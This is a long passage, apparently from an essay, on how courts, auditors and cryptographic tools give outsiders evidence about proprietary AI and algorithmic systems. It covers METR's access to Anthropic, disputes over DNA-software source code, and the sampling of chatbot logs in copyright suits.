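Cryptography is another way to check which model ran. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a system it developed with researchers from several universities and companies. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. When the model responds, the vendor computes a proof that the committed model produced that response. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so outsiders could detect a vendor that committed to one model and answered with another.

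FlashProve, an open-source prototype, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Proving the answers to 500 test questions would take roughly as much computing as answering 35,000 to 47,500 questions without proof. That is far too much for everyday chats but perhaps not for a dispute. A bigger limitation is that a later proof can't show which model the user had spoken to if the vendor made no commitment when it gave the disputed answer. The proof can show only that all the tests ran on one model.

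*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels, with higher levels requiring the auditor to take less on trust. The paper recommends Level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline. Level 2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, and the paper judges that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A challenger who suspects that a vendor has replaced the model that did the harm with a safer one wants that kind of assurance, but in most cases can't yet get it.

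### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are an example of deep access by agreement. METR had already run a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

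METR had much less access for the review it published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

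This one document contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Reviewers can find weaknesses in a report's argument by reading it, but they need the records behind it to find what its writers left out.

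On 15 October Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement, which was covered in the trade press (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

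METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR had "employee-level" access, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

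METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It published that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since records of how a laboratory doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors. But the same reason would cover almost anything interesting in such a review, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

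The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement of what it means, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis, so a good deal of uncertainty remained even after months inside the company.

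The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed "plausible" that the company had exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

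The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Querying Claude could not have shown that the public and private reports differed in emphasis. METR could report this because Anthropic let it read both and publish the comparison. A vendor that expected to be sued over the difference would have had much less reason to agree to that.

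## When courts order or refuse access to a proprietary system

Anthropic chose to let METR read its private records, but someone suing a vendor usually has to ask a judge for access. Two of the usual objections from vendors are that a description of the system is enough and that the vendor's own studies are enough. Courts examined these objections most thoroughly in criminal cases about DNA software, years before anyone sued over a chatbot.

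### Chubbs: is a description enough?

A crime-scene sample may contain small amounts of DNA from several people, which makes it hard to tell whose DNA is there. TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, analyses such mixtures by calculating a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample with how probable they would be if an unrelated person had instead. The result depends on assumptions in about 170,000 lines of source code, which Cybergenetics keeps secret.

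In 2012 California charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old girl in 1977. One laboratory had matched his DNA to a sample from her body and calculated that the profile occurs in about one in 10,000 African Americans. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, whose co-founder, Mark Perlin, reported a match 1.62 quintillion (billion billion) times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him, and asked for the company's source code to question Perlin about the gap between the two figures.

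The trial judge ordered production of the code and was willing to limit who could see it. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecution refused to hand it over, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal overturned his order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*. It held that a defendant must first make a "particularized showing" that a trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defence. Chubbs's DNA expert had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he had not explained how he would use it.

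That complaint about the expert was fair, but the judges' other main reason is much weaker. The defence had received patents, articles and operating manuals, and the judges thought the lawyer's grasp of TrueAllele's method undercut her claim to need the code. But the manuals described only what the program was supposed to do, and the code could differ because a programmer can misread a correct formula or add an undocumented step.

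In 2018 a California appeal court also ruled against access to STRmix, a rival program. A lower court had ordered production of the software, its source code and its developer's internal validation studies, and the appeal court told it to refuse all three, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

No jury tested the TrueAllele result against Chubbs, because he pleaded no contest in 2016. Slides from Cybergenetics (2022) compare nine ways of analysing the data in his case. All nine pointed towards Chubbs, so seeing the source code might not have cleared him. However, the results ranged from about ten thousand to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion, and STRmix's figure was about 66 times lower than TrueAllele's, so the choices inside such a program can evidently change the result a great deal.

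### FST and the undocumented step

When the same question came up in New Jersey, defence lawyers could answer it better by citing the audit of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's medical examiner had developed the program, and prosecutors had relied on it in thousands of cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to produce the program's source code. The audit found an undocumented step that overstated the likelihood of guilt by leaving a section of DNA out of the calculation when the frequencies for that section added up to more than 0.97.

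Users of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA analysis program, were not told about one of its steps, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Scientists had validated the program several times, but reviewers found the problem with that step only once they had the code. The city stopped using FST.

### Pickett: are the developer's studies enough?

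Corey Pickett was one of two men accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017. TrueAllele, a proprietary DNA analysis program, linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. The trial judge held a hearing on whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the program's method, a condition for admitting the results. Mark Perlin, who helped create TrueAllele, testified for two days, and Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining him. The trial judge refused, but in February 2021 three appeal judges unanimously ordered its disclosure to the defence.

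The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six and advised on the seventh. The appeal judges thought that a developer with money at stake should not be the main source of evidence about his own product, though they did not accuse him of bad science. They also noted that none of the studies had examined whether the code implemented the method correctly. The advocacy group Upturn added that the software version used on Pickett's sample was newer than every study.

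The judges also argued, less convincingly, that a breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood test but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so they considered reading the code the closest substitute. But a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often a program implicates someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture. Four of TrueAllele's published studies used such mixtures. These tests can show whether the program implicates the right people, though they can't easily show whether a likelihood ratio should be a quintillion or a million.

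The judges also cited errors in STRmix, which are weaker evidence than the FST example. They acknowledged that ordinary testing, rather than code review, had first detected those errors. STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. In a later case, state prosecutors in New Jersey accused one of the experts behind those briefs of misciting a newspaper article to make the errors look catastrophic. These problems don't affect the FST example, in which the code revealed something that the documents had not.

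In place of *Chubbs*'s demand for proof of necessity, the New Jersey judges set out four things for a trial judge to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering production, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
3. how a protective order or other measure could safeguard the company's property
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had submitted 24 pages explaining what he wanted to examine and why. He had reviewed the code of FST and STRmix, so he could say from experience what a review might find. The judges ordered production of TrueAllele's code and records of its design, testing, bugs and changes.

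### Access that an expert can use

Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's side an inspection on terms that show how a vendor can agree to access while making it nearly useless. An expert could read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes. Any breach, even a careless one, would bring automatic liability of $1 million, and the defence would have to carry $3 million of insurance. The company dropped some of its early conditions, including a demand that the expert hand over his notes, but kept these.

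Perlin had argued against reviewing the code by estimating that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, used the same estimate to reject the terms, because nobody could review that much code with a pen. Adams also wanted to run the program, as well as read it. The judges compared the terms with a model protective order from the federal court in northern California, which handles many valuable patent disputes. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no fixed penalty for a breach.

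The appellate judges left the details to the trial judge, but they accepted that Adams needed to run and test the code. That part of the decision matters most for large AI models, because nobody can usefully read them.

### Twenty-one refusals out of 24

Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts ordered disclosure in only three of them, including *Pickett*. The other two orders came from a federal court and a court in Virginia. All three cases are among the more recent, and in each the defence argued that independent reviewers had found errors in similar software that other methods had missed.

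American courts use several tests for admitting scientific evidence, and under some of them judges expressly consider whether anyone can test the method. The survey gives little sign that courts using these tests order access more often. State courts applying the best known of them, the *Daubert* test, refused all three requests. The one federal court in the survey applied the same test and granted access, but a single case can't show that federal and state courts differ.

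The survey is good evidence that judges tended to side with this vendor. It is much weaker evidence of how someone suing over an AI product would fare, because it covers only one program, in criminal cases. The 21 courts also did not necessarily reach their decisions independently. The New Jersey judges described a "house of cards" in which later courts repeated the reasoning of a 2012 Pennsylvania decision. They traced many of the refusals to that decision, which was made when TrueAllele had only two published studies, both with Perlin as an author.

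Pickett's lawyers could explain what source code might reveal because an earlier court had ordered access to FST's code. The first person to challenge a new kind of system has no such example, which makes this harder to explain. For AI models, published research on similar systems or an open-weight model that an expert can examine freely may provide one.

### Loomis: checking one's own score

Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, when sentencing him. Its developer would not reveal how it calculated his score. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the sentencing was still fair. Cen and colleagues summarise the court's reasons: Loomis could see and dispute the score, he could check the answers and criminal record that went into it, and earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate.

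Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction that belonged to somebody else, but finding out whether the program overestimates the risk for people like Loomis would require results for many other offenders. The court seems to have recognised part of the problem. It required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the method is secret, that scores rest on data about groups, and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The warning is useful to a judge who might trust the score too much, but it doesn't give the defendant a way to find out whether the score is wrong.

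### When a human signs the decision

Vendors and their customers often argue that software only helped a person decide. This argument succeeded in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). Canadian visa officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which displays applicants' details in rows and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The government called it a way of organising information. The court agreed and refused access to the officers' working notes because it considered them marginally relevant at best. The applicants therefore couldn't investigate whether the layout or the ready-made reasons had influenced the officer.

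The insurer UnitedHealth made the same argument with less success. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth says that the program is a guide and that doctors decide. But the plaintiffs are suing for breach of contract, saying the company promised that doctors would make these decisions. Whether doctors did so is therefore the question for trial, and UnitedHealth can't settle it by asserting that they did.

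In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Expert evidence and evidence about other patients would follow only if the plaintiffs survived an attempt to end the case. Cen and colleagues report that a magistrate judge refused in September. She found that the plan might duplicate work, that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery throughout, and that the supposedly narrow first question would amount to trying the named plaintiffs' whole case.

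This ruling let the plaintiffs keep seeking evidence about other patients, but it did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program. The evidence about other patients may be more useful. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected, and disciplined staff who departed from it. If so, a doctor's signature on a refusal is weak evidence that the doctor made the decision, and records of how often doctors overruled the program would be much more informative. The program's publicly reported error rate is about 90%, but only around 0.2% of policyholders appeal. A rate calculated from successful appeals would cover a tiny and probably unrepresentative group, so the plaintiffs also need the wider records.

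### Workday: an algorithm, not a model

Derek Mobley says that software from Workday, which many employers use to screen job applicants, rejected him more than a hundred times because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday compared its product to a spreadsheet that carries out employers' instructions. In July 2024 a judge let the main discrimination claims go ahead, partly because one rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied, which makes it unlikely that a recruiter had considered the application carefully.

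In discovery, the plaintiffs asked for the data that Workday had used to evaluate its skills-matching tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to the company's fact sheet, which mentioned statistical tests for bias in the same tool. According to Cen and colleagues, who worked from the parties' letter to the court, the judge accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry.

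Workday's label for the tool has no bearing on whether anyone tested it. The judge could more usefully have asked whether anyone at the company had ever compared rejection rates by race, age or disability, and where the results were. Accepting the label also gives vendors an incentive not to test for bias, because a company that never tests has no results to hand over.

Workday claimed legal privilege and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, over its internal audits because its in-house lawyers had directed them. It extended the claim to the underlying data because a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. The judge had not yet resolved the dispute and asked for further written argument. A lawyer's reasons for choosing the fields may deserve protection, but the number of older applicants the software rejected is a fact about the software.

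The plaintiffs also wanted records showing who had applied, what scores they received and who advanced. Workday said the records belonged to the employers. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed the employers, they referred the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the data. Workday did agree to produce training data, probably the material from which its model had learned to recognise skills. That data might show why the software treats two skills as similar, but not which applicants it rejected.

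### Secrecy and the case against a privilege

A vendor may concede that material is relevant and still object that it is a trade secret. Perlin's declaration in *Chubbs* makes a good case for strong protection. Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, which it licensed from $60,000, and anyone with the source code could copy it easily. A court can punish someone who leaks the code in breach of a protective order, but it can't make the code secret again. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. Cybergenetics says crime laboratories have used the program in 10,000 criminal cases, and if every defendant could demand the code, hundreds of experts might read it. A company that feared this might stop selling to the courts, which would also hurt innocent people. Cybergenetics credits TrueAllele with helping to exonerate ten people after conviction.

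The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) makes the best-known case against recognising a trade secret privilege in criminal courts, meaning a right to withhold evidence because it is commercially secret. In her view, the privilege harms defendants, has little historical basis in criminal trials and is unnecessary, because judges can already refuse irrelevant requests and put relevant secrets under a protective order. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a business's ideas, and a defendant checking the evidence is not a competitor. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* adds that without the code, Chubbs had to rely on validation studies that developers do almost entirely in-house.

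I can't find a reason in these cases why a protective order would fail if it excluded anyone who works for a competitor.

Pickett's lawyers proposed such an exclusion, and civil courts regularly order companies to show source code to the other side on similar terms. The stronger objection concerns the number of defendants who might ask for access, and a judge can meet it by requiring each one to explain what an expert would look for. That condition need not be as strict as the one in *Chubbs*. California's rule has three steps: the owner proves that the material is secret, the other side proves that it needs the material, and the owner then explains why a protective order would not be enough. Chubbs failed at the second step, so Cybergenetics never had to take the third.

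### A competitor asks for OpenAI's code

A company can more easily defend keeping its system secret when the party seeking access is a competitor. X Corp. and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are suing Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok as well. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request on 22 January 2026 (*X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al*, 2026).

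He found that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that producing it would be disproportionate even if it were relevant. He wrote that a party seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information in other ways. OpenAI had already produced technical documents on the interfaces that connect ChatGPT to other software. It had also offered to give up any argument that relied on source code to show that integrating Grok was technically infeasible, but the plaintiffs had turned the offer down.

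The motion also raised issues other than the code. The two sides had settled their dispute over the deadline for documents and nearly all of their dispute over search terms. The judge asked for further argument on whether OpenAI must also search the records of Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at the company.

This was probably the right result, because OpenAI's offer would have removed the main reason for wanting the code. Other vendors could also remove the need for their code by conceding a technical point they would rather not prove. But the prosecutors in *Pickett* were relying on TrueAllele's result, so they could not have made such an offer without abandoning the DNA evidence. A claim by someone harmed by a chatbot's advice also differs from xAI's, because it is about the system's behaviour. The judge's demand that a party try less sensitive sources first could still apply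 to that person.

### Training data and the cost of producing it

Copyright cases have produced the most detailed arguments about the burden of discovery, because the authors and publishers who sue need to know whether a model learned from their work. Rao and Crudo, two lawyers, explain in *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) that the parties have mostly adapted the rules for inspecting source code. The amount of material makes this difficult. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. In a suit against OpenAI, authors cancelled a search for a single book because it would have taken more than six hours.

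Rao and Crudo advise defendants that they can use this size to their advantage. Meta did so in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors. The court refused to order production of raw data that Meta had collected for fine-tuning, because it was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". The phrase came from a Meta technical paper. Cen and colleagues say Meta was explaining there why it preferred a smaller, better dataset, not how hard the rest would be to produce. The court did order Meta to hand over some of the datasets it had used to train the model on intellectual property issues.

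OpenAI gave the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines (simulated computers) on which their lawyers could search its training data. The newspapers had to design the searches, run them and interpret the results on a system that OpenAI knew far better than they did. By November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours on this work. Then all of their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines.

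The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers for the data loss, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer rely on the recovered data to show where their articles had appeared in the training data. Whoever was at fault, the newspapers' evidence had been stored on equipment that OpenAI controlled. The loss would have been much less serious if the newspapers had been given a daily backup, after a check for OpenAI's secrets.

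The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million separate statements, which OpenAI reasonably called too burdensome. Under the eventual compromise, the newspapers would supply their web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI would search for matches. This search will miss articles that another site has paraphrased, but the people who know the data will run it. A vendor's estimate of the burden often depends on the method it has in mind, so before refusing a search altogether, a judge should ask how burdensome a narrower one would be.

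### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have considered a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, that would apply the standards for expert evidence to some AI output offered without an expert. The existing Rule 702 requires an expert's evidence to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by presenting a program's output through, for example, the technician who ran it. The proposed rule would decide what a jury may hear but would not govern what a vendor must disclose.

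The committee responsible published a draft rule in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Some critics saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem was already arising in criminal cases. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, as its chair reports (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead and to require advance notice and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert.

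The rule could help challengers indirectly, because a party that must prove a program reliable has a reason to obtain evidence from the vendor. It would not have helped Chubbs or Pickett, because Perlin was available as an expert and their cases were in state courts. It would also do little for someone suing over a chatbot's advice, because that person offers the chatbot's words to prove that it gave the advice, not that the advice was reliable.

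In June the evidence committee's parent body sent proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

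## Sampling a model's past outputs as evidence

The newspapers' searches of OpenAI's training data could show which articles its models had learned from, but not whether ChatGPT had repeated them to users. That evidence is in the output logs. Someone suing because a chatbot told them the wrong dose of a medicine would also want the logs, to find out how many other users were told the same dose.

New test queries can't supply this evidence, just as the election test couldn't show how many voters had asked about a deadline. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the copyright cases on 4 September, describes tests by both sides. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copied text in the more than 68,000 answers. Experts for several publishers sent over 250 million prompts, using some models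 and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. By OpenAI's account, they got partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works. Both sides' results come from prompts that experts wrote rather than from questions readers asked.

OpenAI has kept tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, far too many for anyone to read. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses them for storage, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable, and that it would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the *New York Times*. The *Times* and the other news publishers suing OpenAI dispute how hard this is. In a motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI had already built tools for searching conversations when it told the judge it had none (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Even with better tools, handing over every conversation would violate the privacy of hundreds of millions of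 people. Courts in three copyright disputes have ordered samples instead.

### Concord v. Anthropic: 5 million pairs

Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. They asked for users' prompts and Claude's answers relating to lyrics. A magistrate judge decided that a statistically significant sample would be proportionate, and on 23 May 2025 she ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million prompts, each paired with Claude's answer.

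According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Anthropic and the publishers agreed on a 95% confidence level. This means that if someone drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. They also agreed to expect about six relevant pairs in every 100,000. However, Anthropic wanted a 25% margin of error, while the publishers wanted 5%.

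The order does not set out the experts' formula, but its numbers fit the standard one for a margin expressed as a percentage of the rate itself:

n = z² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Here n is the number of records, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected prevalence and r is the margin. The judge chose a margin of about 11.3%:

n = 1.96² × 0.99994 / (0.00006 × 0.113²) ≈ 5.01 million

Anthropic's 25% margin would have required a sample of about 1 million pairs, and the publishers' 5% about 25.6 million. At the hearing, the ranges of margins the two experts accepted overlapped between 10% and 25%, so 11.3% was defensible and close to the publishers' end of the overlap. It is an odd margin to choose, but it is what a sample of exactly 5 million gives, so the judge may well have chosen the sample size first and calculated the margin from it.

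A sample of 5 million should contain about 300 relevant pairs (5,000,000 × 0.00006). For rare items, the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits, and 1.96 / √300 is 11.3%. The precision therefore depends on the 300 hits, but the sample must include the other 4,999,700 pairs because there is no way to find the hits without them.

Anthropic supported its argument for a smaller sample with an expert declaration that cited an article under a false title, with authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's lawyers had introduced the errors by using Claude to format the citation. The article existed and the link worked, but the judge struck out the paragraph containing the citation. She said the error had weakened the expert's credibility and contributed to her decision on the sample size.

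She also told Anthropic to take half the pairs from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. This lets the publishers see whether Claude's behaviour changed once Anthropic knew about the claim, but each half should contain only about 150 hits, which widens the margin of error for each half to 16%. Calculating a single rate for the whole period requires weighting each half by the number of conversations in its period, because pooling them would probably give the weeks before the suit too much influence.

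Larger samples may follow. In July 2026 a judge ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million randomly selected prompts and outputs in the lawsuit over lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026).

### The OpenAI cases: 20 million conversations

In May 2025, the news publishers suing OpenAI in New York proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and they later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In August they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had picked from a list of metadata, such as dates.

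In October OpenAI proposed to search this sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted the whole sample. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, with identifying details removed. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

Wang found that conversations containing copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and the rest to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI says its copying was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying and depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that ordinary conversations could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the publishers' work, even when its answers contain no copied text.

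The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. These gaps matter more than the sample's size, because a larger sample drawn the same way would still exclude those chats. For example, someone who wants to read a paywalled article for free might prefer a temporary chat.

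OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. Experts for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group found a rate of 0.00011%, and experts for the other publishers found lower rates. The lowest, 0.000002%, would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert presumably divided by something other than the number of conversations, perhaps the number of individual answers. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words.

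These results are good for OpenAI, but even a low rate can mean many copies across billions of conversations. A rate of 24 in 20 million implies about 12,000 copies for every 10 billion conversations. Because that estimate rests on only 24 hits, the real figure could easily be anywhere between 8,000 and 18,000. The count also covers only exact copying, so it excludes close summaries of articles, which are another part of the publishers' complaint.

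The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had chosen for the sample, because it had deleted some and failed to process others. They say this left conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web under-represented, and in July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. Random replacements would hardly affect the rate, but 24 could be too low if the replacements disproportionately removed conversations that drew on news sites.

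On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases, quotes the order, and a later court filing by the publishers confirms the order for the larger collection. The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

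OpenAI had objected that these collections were incomplete and unrepresentative. If so, the 88 million conversations can't give a reliable overall rate, even though they outnumber the 20 million by more than four to one. They could still show what ChatGPT did before the filter, because a log containing a copied article proves that the copy reached a user, however the conversation got into the collection.

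### Disney v. Midjourney: 385 jobs per character

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and Warner Bros. followed. Midjourney stores each request and its results as a "job". Two court orders set out an agreed method for sampling these jobs, one for jobs that subscribers made in a private "stealth" mode and the other for public jobs. *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), an article by Minerva26, which sells a research service on electronic discovery, describes the method in detail.

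The two sides first agreed on a set of keywords for each character or group of characters. The jobs that match form a "bucket", and Midjourney produces 385 jobs from each bucket. The number comes from the formula for a margin in percentage points:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16

Rounding up gives 385. Here e is five percentage points, whereas Concord's 11.3% was a percentage of the rate itself. Nobody knows beforehand what share of the jobs in the Darth Vader bucket show Darth Vader, so the calculation uses half (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), the share that needs the largest sample. If 70% of the sampled jobs show him, the true share is probably between 65% and 75%.

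The formula does not include the size of the bucket, so a random 385 jobs estimate the share about as well for 50 million jobs as for 50,000. The size does matter when somebody converts the share into a number of pictures, because five percentage points is 2,500 jobs in the small bucket and 2.5 million in the large one. Minerva26 expects a dispute over this if damages come to depend on the number of infringing outputs. They may not, because American law sets one kind of copyright damages by the number of works infringed, regardless of the number of copies.

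### Why the right size depends on rarity

A sample of 385 would have been nearly useless in Concord. At a prevalence of 0.00006, it would contain 0.023 relevant pairs on average and have about a 98% chance (0.99994³⁸⁵) of containing none. Anthropic could then have reported truthfully that a random sample showed no lyrics, but that result would also have been compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.8%, about 130 times the rate both sides expected.

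| Share of records showing the conduct | Average hits in 385 records | Chance that 385 records show none | Records needed for about 300 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 193 | Practically zero | 600 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.04% | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 68% | 300,000 |
| 0.006% (Concord's expected rate) | 0.02 | 98% | 5 million |
| 0.00012% (OpenAI's count of verbatim copying) | 0.0005 | 99.95% | 250 million |

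Midjourney can use small samples because it searches by keyword before it samples. Pictures of Scooby-Doo are presumably rare among all the pictures its users have made, but they should be common among jobs whose prompts contain his name. If the keywords also bring in many irrelevant jobs, the estimate becomes less useful. Eight hits in a sample of 383 would put the share of relevant jobs among the keyword matches at roughly 1% to 4%, and the top of that range is four times the bottom. Minerva26 is right to warn about this case, but the range it gives, 35% to 97%, seems to be for the proportion of relevant documents a search found when it found six of eight.

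The same method could work for a chatbot that sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The vendor could collect every conversation that names the medicine and asks about a dose, then sample them at random. But if one answer in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 385 conversations will probably contain no errors. The judge would learn from a small pilot sample that the errors were rare before she set the final sample size, and the vendor would then have to produce several hundred thousand conversations or find a narrower search.

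### Checking that a sample is honest

A vendor that draws its own sample could leave out the worst records, and its opponent would normally have no way to tell. Midjourney's method makes this much harder:

1. Midjourney searches its database with the agreed keywords and collects the identifier of every matching job.
2. It puts each identifier through SHA-256, a public hash function that turns it into a very large number. The same identifier always gives the same number, which has nothing to do with what the picture shows.
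3. It sorts the numbers and selects the jobs with the 385 lowest.
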